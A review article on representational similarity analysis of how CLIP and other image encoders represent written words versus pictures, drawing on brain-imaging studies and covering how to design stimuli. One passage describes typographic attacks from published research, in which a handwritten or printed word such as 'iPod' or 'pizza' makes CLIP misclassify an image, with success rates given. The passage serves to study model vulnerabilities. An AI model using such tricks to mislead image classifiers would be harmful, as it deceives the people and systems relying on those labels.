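# Representational similarity analysis of written words and pictures in CLIP and other image encoders

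## Background: CLIP, writing inside images, and the origin of the method

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for studying how a brain or a computer model represents a set of stimuli, such as pictures of objects. The researcher records the system's response to each picture, measures how much the responses to each pair of pictures differ, and enters the results in a table. Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brains with each other and with models. Since 2022, researchers have also applied it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, to find out whether CLIP represents an image of the written word "dog" the way it represents a picture of a dog.

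### How CLIP works

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP from two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image's pixels into a vector, a list of numbers. The text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. The text encoder receives text as coded pieces of words, whereas the image encoder receives any words in an image as pixels, like the rest of the image.

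Each network computes in layers. An image's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for that image. The activation at the encoder's output has a separate name, the embedding, because CLIP uses it to match images with texts. CLIP matches them by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

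The team gathered 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. They first trained the system to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write all sorts of things next to a picture. They then switched to the easier task of picking out which caption belongs to which image. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. The system computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption in the batch, over a billion combinations in all. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the score for the true pairs and lower it for the rest. The method is called "contrastive" because it contrasts true pairs with false ones. Any pattern of pixels that helps to find the right caption lowers the training error, so the task does not separate what an image depicts from what somebody has written in it.

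CLIP can also use this matching to classify images. To sort photographs by animal, a user writes one sentence for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns the sentences into vectors, and CLIP chooses the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's embedding. Full sentences work better than bare labels because single-word captions were rare in the training data. They raised accuracy by 1.3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of the collection's labelled examples.

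A classifier of this type can only choose among the labels the user supplies. If the only labels are "apple" and "iPod", it cannot return "an apple with a note stuck to it".

### Printed words and wrong labels

CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note reading "iPod" was attached to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes this demonstration, which comes from experiments by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. That paper is mainly about single units of the image encoder that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. According to its contribution notes, Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read, and he then proposed that printed words might fool it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary for a wider public,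 points out that such an attack needs only pen and paper.

Goh and colleagues automated the test with handwritten notes so that they could measure a success rate. They printed a word at the same eight positions on photographs from ImageNet and recorded how the classification changed. For a plain photograph of a chihuahua, the top label was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" printed over the dog, "pizza" received 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

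They then wrote each chosen word on 1,000 photographs. The word "trash" changed the classification of 95.4% of them to "waste container", and "shark" changed 62.2% to "great white shark". "Meow" changed 46.5% to "Siamese cat", and a row of dollar signs changed 36.4% to "piggy bank". The lettering altered only 7 to 8% of the pixels. The team had searched for words that worked, partly by going through all the short ImageNet class names, so these rates show how strong the effect can get rather than the average for arbitrary words.

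The success rates in this test come from a linear classifier that takes the image encoder's activations as its input and does not use the text encoder. So the lettering changes the image encoder's own output, and the error does not arise only when CLIP compares an image with a written label. Also, "meow" and "trash" are not the names of the classes they lead to, so a system that only matched identical letter strings would not make those errors. However, the captions of cat pictures may well contain "meow" often enough to explain the error with that word.

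Goh and colleagues compared the errors with the Stroop effect in people. When the word "red" is printed in blue, people name the ink colour more slowly and make more mistakes than when word and ink match. A network takes the same time for every image, so a conflict between word and colour can only affect its answers. When the team asked CLIP to classify such words by their colour, its error rate on the mismatched ones was very high.

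### Why an image encoder learns to read

CLIP learns to recognize words in images even though it is not trained to transcribe text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, traced this ability to the captions in its training data. For example, booksellers often caption a picture of a book cover with the title, which is also printed on the cover. An encoder can match that image to its caption from the printed letters alone.

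They looked for such captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web, by running text-detection software on the images and comparing the words it found with each caption. The software found text in 54.6% of the images. In about 61% of those, at least one of the words also appeared in the caption. The paper's introduction gives this share as over 90%, which its own counts do not support. Across the whole collection, about 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near-matches, where the software may have misread a letter.

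Counting repeated words does not show that CLIP depends on them, so Lin and colleagues painted over the lettering and had one of OpenAI's CLIP models score each image against its caption again. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.336 with the text in place to 0.299 when they removed only the words that the caption repeated. Painting over regions of similar shape, taken from the text areas of other images, left it at 0.334, so the damage to the picture explains very little of the drop. Some images scored higher without their text, as one would expect where the lettering had no bearing on the caption.

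Their training experiments are better evidence of cause. They trained new CLIP models under identical settings on different subsets of LAION-2B. The models trained only on images containing text became the best at matching an image of a printed word to the word itself, but they were poor at recognising objects. With 12 million training pairs and one type of image encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 12.9% after training on images with text, 31.4% after training on a random sample and 37.0% after training on images without text. The harm came from captions that repeated the text in the images, not from the text itself. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, every image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, and ImageNet accuracy was level with that after training on a random sample.

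They also trained a model on 107 million pairs in which the software had found no text at all. The average similarity between an image of a word and the word itself was 0.163 for this model and 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. The two models also differ in the size and source of their training data, so the gap is not purely an effect of the filter.

OpenAI did not train CLIP on LAION-2B, so these findings may not fully explain its model. LAION-2B's makers also used OpenAI's CLIP to select the image-caption pairs, keeping only those with a similarity of at least 0.28. If CLIP gave high scores to captions that repeat printed text, the selection would have favoured those captions. Lin and colleagues also examined CC12M, a smaller web collection whose makers did not use CLIP for the selection. In CC12M, 37% of the images contained text and about 6% of caption words repeated it. Repetition is therefore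 common on the web even without selection by CLIP, but the LAION figures probably overstate it. The experiments show that captions repeating printed text are enough to produce a model that reads. Such captions probably also explain why OpenAI's model reads, but no one has measured this on its training data.

*Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) reviews several studies from 2025 that extend and qualify this explanation. Liu and colleagues compared CLIP with DINO, an image encoder trained on images without captions. According to the review, text-rich training data explained a substantial part of CLIP's lead in recognising text, and learning from language gave a further advantage. Fan and colleagues then found that larger models trained without captions could make up for some of that further advantage, so captions are not the only way to train an encoder that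 recognises letters. Park and colleagues found that the recognition of written text appears abruptly during training, while its connection with meaning develops more gradually.

### One representation or two

That difference in timing suggests that the repeated-caption explanation is incomplete. A caption that repeats the printed word "dog" trains the image encoder to place an image of the word close to the text "dog", and an ordinary caption trains it to place a photograph of the animal close to the same text. Both images then match the same label, but the encoder may still treat them differently.

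This is because the scores are low. In the measurements by Lin and colleagues, an image and its true caption had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3, or an angle of more than 70 degrees. If two images each have a similarity of 0.3 with the same text, the similarity between them can be anywhere from about −0.8 to 1.

The printed word "dog" and a picture of a dog could end up with the same label in two ways. The image encoder might convert them into a common representation, so that its activations reflect "dog" whether the image shows the word or the animal. Or it might represent them separately all the way to its output, with the text encoder's vector for "dog" close enough to each of them to be the best match. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-Biased Image Classification*, posed the question in roughly this form and used RSA as one of their tests. They took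 it from research on people, where most theories assume that a written word and a picture activate a shared meaning. An apple with "iPod" written on it would fool CLIP in either case, so distinguishing the two explanations requires examining the activations as well as the labels.

### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA under that name in 2008, in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, to address the difficulty of comparing very different kinds of activations. A brain scanner measures a signal related to blood flow in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many cells. An electrode picks up the electrical pulses of individual cells. A layer of an artificial network produces numbers with no physical unit. Voxels, cells and network units differ in number, and nobody can say which correspond to which.

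The researcher shows the same pictures to each system and, within each system, compares the response to every picture with the response to every other. The results go into a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with one row and one column for each picture. The cell where the row "dog" meets the column "hammer" holds a number for how differently the system responded to the two. Four pictures give six pairs, and 100 pictures give 4,950. Because the pictures are the same, an RDM from a brain scan and an RDM from a network have the same rows and columns, so the researcher can check whether the pairs with high values in one also have high values in the other.

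*Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a 2025 primer, illustrates the idea with the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, whose layouts can be compared even though the cities differ enormously in area. This also works between human brains. Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell (2013) explain in *Examining Similarity Structure* that one can compare two people's tables without lining up their brains voxel by voxel, even when the scans contain different numbers of voxels. A more recent example is *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a 2025 study that built RDMs for 24 objects from brain scans, from electrical recordings on the scalp and from the layers of an artificial network, and then correlated them.

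The idea is older than the 2008 paper by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, which offered a general framework for relating brain measurements, behaviour and computational models. The review *Representational maps in the brain* traces the idea to psychologists who compared the similarities among stimuli with the similarities among people's internal representations of them. It also places the first application to human brain scans before 2008.

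A companion study from the same year, by Kriegeskorte, Mur and a larger group, used the framework to compare humans and monkeys. It examined the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that contributes to recognising objects. Both species saw the same 92 pictures of animate and inanimate things. The human data were brain scans and the monkey data were recordings of single cells, so the raw data had only the pictures in common. The two RDMs still agreed considerably. In both species, the responses separated animate from inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed their own groups among the animate ones. The RDMs also agreed on some of the finer differences between pictures within a category.

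Other work fits this result. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, reports recordings from 674 cells in two monkeys, made one or two cells at a time over several months with the same 1,084 pictures. Pictures from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns across the cells, although earlier work had found that single cells respond to moderately complex physical features. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge two objects as similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in human inferotemporal cortex. Agreement between RDMs shows that the relations among pictures are similar, but it doesn't show whether any cell in the monkey does the same job as any cell in the human.

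CLIP is an easier case in one respect. Printed words and pictures pass through the same image encoder, so their activations share units, and one can measure the dissimilarity between a word and a picture directly as well as compare whole tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the other use of the table that also applies to CLIP, which is to show which distinctions between stimuli a system emphasises and which it plays down. Given pictures of dogs and hammers together with images of the words "dog" and "hammer", an encoder might group the images by meaning, or it might separate those with lettering from those without.

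## Deciding what would count as representing a word like a picture

An encoder could group words and pictures "by meaning" in more than one way, so a researcher has to decide in advance which dissimilarities would support which conclusion. For example, a study might use photographs of a dog, a cat, a car and a cart, plus four images that each show one of these names on a plain background. Comparing the encoder's activations for these eight images gives three dissimilarity matrices. Two are within-condition matrices, one comparing pictures with pictures and the other words with words, and each contains six pairs. The third is a between-condition matrix, with the four words in the rows and the four pictures in the columns. Four of its 16 cells compare a word with the picture it names.

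These names are useful because similarity in spelling mostly does not match similarity in meaning. Dogs and cats are similar animals, but "dog" and "cat" have no letter in common. "Cat" is one letter away from both "car" and "cart", yet a cat has little to do with either vehicle. "Car" and "cart" are close in both spelling and meaning, so that pair cannot help separate the effects of spelling and meaning.

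### Three arrangements and their tables

In an intermingled arrangement, the encoder has one region for dogs, where images of the word "dog" lie among pictures of the animal.

In an arrangement with matching layouts, words and pictures lie in separate regions, but the words have the same relations to each other as the pictures do. For example, the word "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "car", as with their pictures, but no word is close to any picture.

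In a letters-only arrangement, the words also lie apart from the pictures, and their positions depend on spelling and shape. "Cat", "car" and "cart" are close together, and "dog" is farther away.

| Pair of images | Intermingled | Matching layouts | Letters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog, picture of a cat | low | low | low |
| Picture of a cat, picture of a car | high | high | high |
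| Word "dog", word "cat" | low | low | high |
| Word "cat", word "car" | high | high | low |
| Word "dog", picture of a dog | low | high | high |
| Word "dog", picture of a car | high | high | high |

*Dissimilarities to expect under each arrangement*

The picture-picture table is the same in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them. It is still needed to show that the pictures have a layout the words could match, with the dog nearer to the cat than to the car.

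The word-word table can distinguish the letters-only arrangement from the other two, but it cannot distinguish intermingling from matching layouts, because words that lie among their pictures also have the pictures' layout. Only the word-picture table can distinguish those two, and the overall level of its dissimilarities matters as well as their pattern. Suppose the encoder shifts every word by the same amount in a direction unrelated to the differences between dogs, cats and cars. Each word is then far from all the pictures but still slightly closer to its own. A researcher who only checked whether the matching cells were the lowest in their rows would mistake this for intermingling. If the words instead have the pictures' layout but along different directions, the matching cells may not stand out.

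The dissimilarity between a word and a picture also has to be judged against a baseline. The dissimilarity between two different photographs of dogs is a fairer baseline than zero, which is the dissimilarity between a picture and itself and which no printed word could reach. If the word "dog" is about as far from a dog photograph as another dog photograph is, the encoder has intermingled the word with the photographs.

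Real encoders may fall between the three arrangements. The word-word table could reflect both spelling and meaning, and the mixture could change from layer to layer. The arrangements are therefore reference points, and a result can be closer to one without matching it exactly.

### Why a changed label cannot decide

CLIP could misclassify the apple with the "iPod" note under any of these arrangements, as an invented example shows. Suppose the image encoder gives pictures of cats, pictures of dogs, the written word "cat" and the written word "dog" each their own direction, all at right angles to each other. Suppose also that the text encoder places the label "dog" halfway between the two dog directions and the label "cat" halfway between the two cat directions.

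Suppose the word "dog" is printed over a picture of a cat and contributes twice as much to the embedding as the picture does. The embedding's cosine similarity is 0.63 with the label "dog" and 0.32 with the label "cat", so CLIP labels the image "dog", but only because the word contributes more than the picture. The similarity between the word "dog" and a picture of a dog is exactly zero in this example.

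Lemesle and colleagues point out that separate representations could also explain errors in which the printed word is not among the available labels. If printing "dog" on a picture of a chair changes the answer to "animal", the label "animal" may just be close to the word "dog" as well as to pictures of animals.

The linear classifier that Goh and colleagues used is slightly more informative, because it learned its classes from photographs. When the word "trash" pushes a photograph into the class "waste container", it must move the activation in a direction that the classifier uses to recognize pictures of waste containers. This result counts somewhat against a letters-only arrangement, although some of the training photographs may contain writing. It doesn't distinguish intermingling from matching layouts, because the word could move the activation in the right direction and still leave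 it far from the activation for any picture of a waste container.

### Picture-word interference in people

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people long before CLIP. In a picture-word interference experiment, a person names a picture while trying to ignore a word printed on it. The word slows the answer, and the delay depends on the word's meaning. For example, "cat" printed on a picture of a dog slows people more than an unrelated word does. Lemesle and colleagues trace this finding about meaning to Rosinski (1977) and Lupker (1979).

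The extra delay is small but well established. Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues (2020) combined up to 105 experiments in *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?* and estimated the delay at about 21 milliseconds, with a 95% credible interval of 18 to 24. Of the factors they examined, only repetition and the time between the word's appearance and the picture's had a detectable effect on its size.

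This extra delay matters more here than the interference itself, because it means that the meanings of the word and the picture affect each other at some point before the person speaks. If people simply gave priority to print, "cat" and "table" should slow the naming of a pictured dog equally.

Psychologists disagree about where a printed word interferes with naming a picture. On the lexical selection account, a picture of a dog activates the meaning "dog" and, more weakly, related meanings such as "cat". The printed word "cat" adds to that weaker activation, so "cat" competes more strongly to be the word the person chooses. On the response selection account, the conflict comes later, closer to the decision about what to say. The printed word is ready as a possible answer before the picture's name is, and the person has to reject it. Rejecting "cat" takes longer than rejecting "table" because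 "cat" is a plausible answer when the picture shows an animal.

Some findings are difficult for lexical selection to explain. If activation drives the competition, a more strongly activated word should interfere more, but Lemesle and colleagues note that this does not always happen. The best-known exception is a 2003 experiment by Miozzo and Caramazza, in which common words interfered less than rare ones. *When words collide* revisits that experiment with meta-analyses of 26 datasets. Response selection can accommodate the result if people reject common words sooner, because it does not tie the delay directly to activation strength. Bürki and colleagues still treat the origin of the effect as an open question.

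Both accounts nevertheless assume shared meanings and differ over what happens next. Lemesle and colleagues applied this division into stages to CLIP, treating the image encoder as the stage that activates meanings and the comparison with the text encoder's labels as the stage that selects an answer.

Reaction times alone are not enough to determine which arrangement the human brain uses. An extra 21 milliseconds could arise whether words and pictures were intermingled or had separate representations with links between those of similar meaning. The Flowers team, which wrote the 2022 CLIP paper, makes the general point in a blog post that two systems can behave alike for quite different reasons.

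### Comparing words with pictures in the brain

The same post cites a 2009 study by Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded from single cells in patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Some cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, responded selectively to one person, both to a portrait and to the written name. This is what intermingling would look like in a single cell, but it does not show how a whole population of cells arranges words and pictures, which the three tables describe.

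#### Matching layouts

Devereux, Clarke and colleagues (2013) made the most direct comparison of layouts in *Representational Similarity Analysis Reveals Commonalities and Differences in the Semantic Processing of Words and Objects*. They scanned 14 people who saw 60 things from six categories (animals, clothing, insects, tools, vegetables and vehicles), first as written words and then as pictures. This order was meant to make people less likely to recall the particular picture while reading. Participants said aloud what kind of thing each item was.

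The team first compared the brain's RDMs with a model matrix, which is an RDM built from a hypothesis. Theirs gave pairs of items from the same category a low dissimilarity and all other pairs a high one. It fitted both the responses to words and the responses to pictures in several regions of the left hemisphere, including the posterior middle temporal gyrus (on the side of the brain) and the intraparietal sulcus (a groove higher up and towards the back).

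They then correlated the word RDM directly with the picture RDM, using all 1,770 pairs of items. The correlation was statistically significant in the left intraparietal sulcus (0.207) but not in the left posterior middle temporal gyrus (0.078). So words and pictures can both follow a category model in the same region without having the same layout. This is possible because a coarse model doesn't predict whether a hammer should be closer to a saw or to a screwdriver.

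The result for the intraparietal sulcus supports the idea that words and pictures have matching layouts there, although a correlation of 0.207 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Devereux and colleagues did not report a table comparing words with pictures, so their data cannot show whether the two are also intermingled. Another concern is that people gave the same spoken answer to the word "hammer" and to the picture, which is probably why the areas that control speech movements had similar RDMs for words and pictures. The team responds that the word RDM from the intraparietal sulcus did not match the picture responses in those speech areas.

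In *Representation of Semantic Similarity in the Left Intraparietal Sulcus*, Neyens, Bruffaerts and colleagues (2017) showed 31 people pictures of 12 musical instruments and 12 vehicles without giving them a task. Objects with similar meanings again evoked similar patterns in the middle part of the left intraparietal sulcus, so the spoken answers are a less likely explanation for the earlier result with pictures. The experiment included no written words, so it could not repeat the comparison between words and pictures.

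Their study also illustrates how hard it is to separate meaning from appearance in pictures. They passed the same 24 pictures through AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. The correlation between the pictures' similarity in the network and their similarity in meaning rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A picture-picture table can therefore reflect meaning even in a network that has never learned from sentences. This is another reason that table alone cannot settle the question for CLIP.

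#### Carrying a distinction from words to pictures

Pattern decoding, a different method, tests whether a distinction learned from words also works for pictures. Fairhall and Caramazza (2013), in *Brain Regions That Represent Amodal Conceptual Knowledge*, scanned 20 people while they judged how typical various fruits, tools, clothes, mammals and birds were of their categories. Each category had 32 members, shown as words and as pictures. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two categories using the brain's responses to words, tested it on the responses to pictures, and then did the reverse. Accuracy was 59 to 63% in six regions, mainly in the left hemisphere, compared with 50% for guessing.

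This is the closest these scans come to evidence for intermingling, but it falls short. The classifier can carry over only if the difference between fruits and tools points in roughly the same direction for words as for pictures. The words may still lie far from the pictures, provided the shift between them preserves that difference. The result therefore fits intermingling, but it fits equally well with matching layouts in which every word is shifted by the same amount.

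Fairhall and Caramazza also used RSA to test whether categories with related meanings had more similar patterns. They measured neural dissimilarity by how well the classifier separated each pair of categories, and difference in meaning by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The two measures agreed in only two of the six regions: the posterior middle and inferior temporal gyrus, and the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain.

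The first of these does not necessarily contradict Devereux and colleagues, who found no match between words and pictures in the posterior middle temporal gyrus. The peaks reported in the two studies are about 23 millimetres apart, so the studies may well concern different tissue. They also made different comparisons. Fairhall and Caramazza averaged over 32 objects and compared five categories. Devereux and colleagues needed agreement between individual items, which is a harder test, so a region could easily show a match in the category comparison but not in theirs.

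In the visual cortex, by contrast, a classifier could tell the categories of pictures apart but not the categories of words, using about 5,000 voxels in areas that help to recognise objects. Outside the six shared regions, the places that best distinguished categories of pictures tended to be worse at distinguishing categories of words. This is evidence against both intermingling and matching layouts in those areas. A letters-only arrangement would fit the results, but the study did not test whether similarly spelled words had similar patterns.

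The boundary is not settled, though. *Evidence for similar patterns of neural activity*, a 2017 study of natural scenes, found that classifiers did transfer between phrases and pictures in parietal and frontal areas and in occipitotemporal cortex, which includes part of the visual system. The disagreement may arise because this study used scenes and phrases rather than single objects and their names.

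#### Words without pictures

Some brain studies cited on this question cannot distinguish between the arrangements because their participants saw no pictures. In *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010) scanned 11 people who read 60 nouns and thought about each object's properties. The brain responses varied along three main dimensions, which the team interpreted as handling, shelter and eating. This is evidence against a letters-only arrangement across the brain as a whole, but there are no responses to pictures to compare with the responses to words.

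Bruffaerts, Dupont and colleagues (2013), in *Similarity of fMRI activity patterns in left perirhinal cortex reflects semantic similarity*, showed people both words and pictures. In the left perirhinal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, words with similar meanings evoked similar patterns, and the result held in a second group of 16 people. For pictures the effect was not significant. This result fits none of the three arrangements well, since all of them assume that the pictures are laid out by meaning. Testing words still has an advantage because, as Bruffaerts and colleagues point out, an effect specific to words cannot come from objects that look alike.

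The most obvious place to look for a letters-only arrangement is the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds to written words in many writing systems. In *Representational similarity analysis reveals task-dependent semantic influence*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2018) scanned 19 people reading 45 Chinese words. Each word belonged to one of three kinds (people, objects or places) and one of three themes (school, medicine or sport), so "teacher" shared a kind with "doctor" and a theme with "classroom". Participants sorted the words by kind in some runs and by theme in others.

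The area's patterns reflected spelling, measured by the components the characters shared, and meaning, but only the aspect of meaning that the task required. The patterns correlated with a model matrix for kind at about 0.03 when people sorted by kind, and with one for theme at about 0.02 when they sorted by theme. In each task, the other matrix had no detectable effect. These correlations are very small, but they remained after the team controlled for spelling, sound, overlapping pixels and how often words occur together. In an area defined by anatomy alone, the spelling effect was clear only when the team combined the two tasks.

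So even here, the arrangement of words does not depend only on their letters, at least while people are thinking about what the words mean. The experiment included no pictures, so it can't show whether the part of the arrangement that reflects meaning matches the arrangement of pictures. The effect of the task has no counterpart in CLIP's image encoder, which receives no instructions and gives the same activation for the same image every time.

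The Chinese words also posed a problem that applies to any test of CLIP. Many characters contain a component that hints at their meaning, and the characters for "cat", "dog", "wolf" and "fox" all share one. Words of the same kind therefore tended to be spelled alike (the two model matrices had a correlation of 0.107), so an arrangement based only on spelling could have looked slightly like one based on meaning. English has the same problem with pairs such as "car" and "cart". A researcher can avoid such pairs when choosing words, or measure the similarity in spelling and remove its contribution afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did.

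## Making the images and their controls

Besides choosing the words, a researcher has to decide how to show them, mainly whether to print them over pictures or on their own.

### Words over pictures

When a word covers part of a picture, both affect the encoder's activation. This design therefore suits questions about how the two compete, such as why CLIP labels an apple "iPod" when that word is written on it, and a researcher can measure label switching on the same images. But each activation mixes the effects of the picture, the word and the loss of whatever the word hides. Lemesle and colleagues placed their words in the centre of the image and chose a size that left most of the object visible, though a long word still hides more than a short one.

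Printing a single word, such as "animal", on every picture gives a within-condition matrix that is hard to interpret. If the word adds the same vector to every activation, the Euclidean distances between activations stay the same, whether that vector points towards animal pictures or somewhere else. Cosine dissimilarities tend to fall, but mainly because all the activations now share a component.

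A between-condition matrix is more informative. Its rows could be plain pictures, and its columns pictures of chairs with either "animal" or "vehicle" printed on them. If "animal" moves the chairs closer to the plain pictures of animals than "vehicle" does, the word's effect depends on its meaning, which is evidence against an arrangement based only on letters. However, the comparison can't distinguish intermingling from matching layouts, because any shift that all words share affects both sets of chairs and largely cancels out.

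### Words alone

With an image that shows only the word, the researcher can measure the word's activation separately. The researcher can then fill in the word-word and word-picture tables and, in principle, distinguish all three arrangements.

A word on a white background looks very different from a photograph. It has sharp edges, few colours and no shading, and most of the image is empty. These differences can raise every dissimilarity in the word-picture table and hide an overlap in meaning. A meaningless letter string on the same background provides a baseline. If "dog" is no closer to photographs of dogs than the string is, the table gives no evidence that the encoder links the word to the animal.

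Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) combined the two designs in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They printed every word on the same 96 background photographs, subtracted the activation for an unreadable version of each image, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each word in activation space. They then compared these directions with those of pictured objects. The method also removes any shift that all words share, so it can test for matching layouts but not for full intermingling.

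### Choosing the words

Each word should name one kind of object. Gjølbye and colleagues excluded "crane", which names both a bird and a machine, so its row in the word-picture table could show two weak matches instead of one clear one. For their comparison with pictures, they used only names that belonged to a single class of ImageNet photographs, and they dropped plurals, brands and words that occur less than once per million words of English. An encoder may never have learned a rare word, and then the word's row will look like that of a meaningless string. The team ended up with 200 names. A language model, not human raters, checked whether each name was clear on its own.

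A basic word such as "dog" has its own pictures, while a broad word such as "animal" should be close to pictures of many different animals. A researcher who includes both category levels in one table therefore has to decide beforehand which cells count as matches. The same word can also appear at both levels in an existing word list, as Lemesle and colleagues found with "person", which they kept only as a broad category.

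Categories should not differ in word length or spelling. If most of the animals in a list have short names and most of the tools have long ones, the word-word table will show animal and tool blocks that are due to word length. Re-sorting the rows by length can expose this, because short words from different categories will then form a block. Abstract words tend to be longer than concrete ones, so to compare the two, Karki and colleagues selected 500 of each with identical length distributions.

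Gjølbye and colleagues also balanced spelling. They divided 384 nouns from six categories into four groups of similarly spelled words, with 16 words from each category in every group. A word's spelling group therefore gives no clue to its category, although a single feature of its spelling, such as its ending, still might.

### Printing the words

#### Font

If different words appear in different fonts, the table may show a block for each font. Using one font throughout avoids this, but the result may hold only for that font. Printing every word in several fonts is safer. Gjølbye and colleagues used six serif and sans-serif fonts, one of them monospaced.

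#### Size

At a fixed font size, longer words are wider, so blocks can reflect differences in width. Matching the words for length is a better solution than stretching them all to the same width, which gives short words taller letters, so blocks can reflect differences in height.

The lettering also has to fit within the part of the image that the encoder receives. For many encoders this is only the centre, and cropping can turn "cart" into "car". Gjølbye and colleagues kept all lettering within the central 224 pixels of a 256-pixel image. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP images of colour words in various inks. CLIP's answers matched the printed word for 97% of the images at 48 point but only 77% at 108 point, where words overflowed the image.

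#### Colour

If the animal words are red and the tool words blue, the animal words may form a block in the dissimilarity table only because they are all red. Teker and colleagues avoided this by printing each of ten colour words once in each of ten inks, so that the word doesn't predict the ink or the ink the word. They also made a greyscale set of the words. Contrast has to be high enough for the encoder to read the word. When the letters had the same colour as the background, CLIP's answers never matched the word. Unreadable words would produce a word-word table with low dissimilarities throughout, which a researcher could mistake for a finding about meaning.

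#### Position

A vision transformer, the type of network in many CLIP image encoders, first cuts the image into square patches. Words that share letters in the same positions therefore produce similar patches, even before the network is trained. Gjølbye and colleagues tested an untrained vision transformer and found that for 33% of 150 words, the ten nearest of 1,560 candidates included a word that differed by one letter, compared with 0.6% by chance.

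The same network found the plural for only 1 of 40 nouns. Most of the one-letter changes replaced a letter and left the others in place, but adding an "s" to a centred word widens it and moves all the other letters. In the word-word table, this error appears as low values for pairs such as "horse" and "house", but not necessarily for "road" and "roads". Moving the words between renderings makes a result depend less on one position. Passing the images through an untrained network gives a table that reflects only visual form.

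#### Background

Every word needs the same set of backgrounds, or the table may group words by background. If a photograph is used both as a background and as one of the pictures, the word's image and the picture share pixels, so Gjølbye and colleagues kept the two sets of photographs separate. A photographic background may also show the object that the word names. This occurred for 22 of their 200 names, on one background each, but removing those backgrounds changed the average match between these names and their objects by less than 0.006 in every model.

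#### Number of renderings

With only one rendering per word, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the word from the effects of its font, size and position. Averaging over several renderings reduces this problem, but detecting subtle relations in meaning may require many. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how often a word's synonym was among its ten nearest neighbours in DINOv3-H, a recent version of DINO, an encoder trained without captions. The rate was about 2% with four renderings per word and 6% with 96, although they counted the queries slightly differently in the two cases. Their full set of words and controls for the word-word comparisons contained 299,808 images.

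### Pseudowords

Pseudowords test whether an effect requires a meaningful word or only something that looks like one. Keuleers and Brysbaert (2010) introduced *Wuggy*, a program that generates them from a real word. It works with the parts of syllables: the opening consonants, the vowel and the closing consonants. According to Wuggy's documentation, older lists combined parts that the language allows, which produces an enormous number of combinations for longer words. *Constructing Pseudowords with Constraints on Morphological Features*, a study of Polish pseudowords, explains that Wuggy instead builds chains from pairs of parts that follow each other in real words. It then looks for strings that have the same syllable structure as the original word and whose parts follow each other about as often as the original's do.

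Lemesle and colleagues used Wuggy, a pseudoword generator, to make "atipol" and "alipil" from "animal". Printed on pictures, these pseudowords changed 27% and 28% of CLIP's labels, compared with 58% for "animal". An unpronounceable string, "mzwxnmsczp", changed 18%. Lettering therefore has some effect even without meaning, so a picture with a pseudoword on it is a fairer baseline than a picture with no lettering.

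The program's output needs checking. *The English Pseudoword Lexicon Project* began with 49,666 strings from Wuggy and kept 19,694 after removing those that were too long, occurred in real texts or had word-like endings. *Why 'piss' is ruder than 'pee'?*, a study of sound and emotion in German, discarded strings that were one letter away from a real word or sounded like one, as "absads" sounds like "Absatz" (paragraph).

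Teker and colleagues used their own method to scramble the letters of colour words, producing strings such as "GRIV" and "GREL". CLIP sometimes output "green" when "GRIV" appeared in red ink, so the string was still linked to green.

### Spelling neighbours

A real word with similar spelling and an unrelated meaning is a stricter test. Karki and colleagues paired 90 object names with words one letter away, such as "horse" with "house" and "goose" with "noose", and rendered both on a canvas of the same size. They took the cosine similarity between the object's name and a photograph of the object, and subtracted the similarity between the other word and that photograph. If the encoder relies on the general look of the word, the difference should be close to zero. A positive difference means the correct letter makes the word more similar to the photograph. This control applies to the word-picture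 table.

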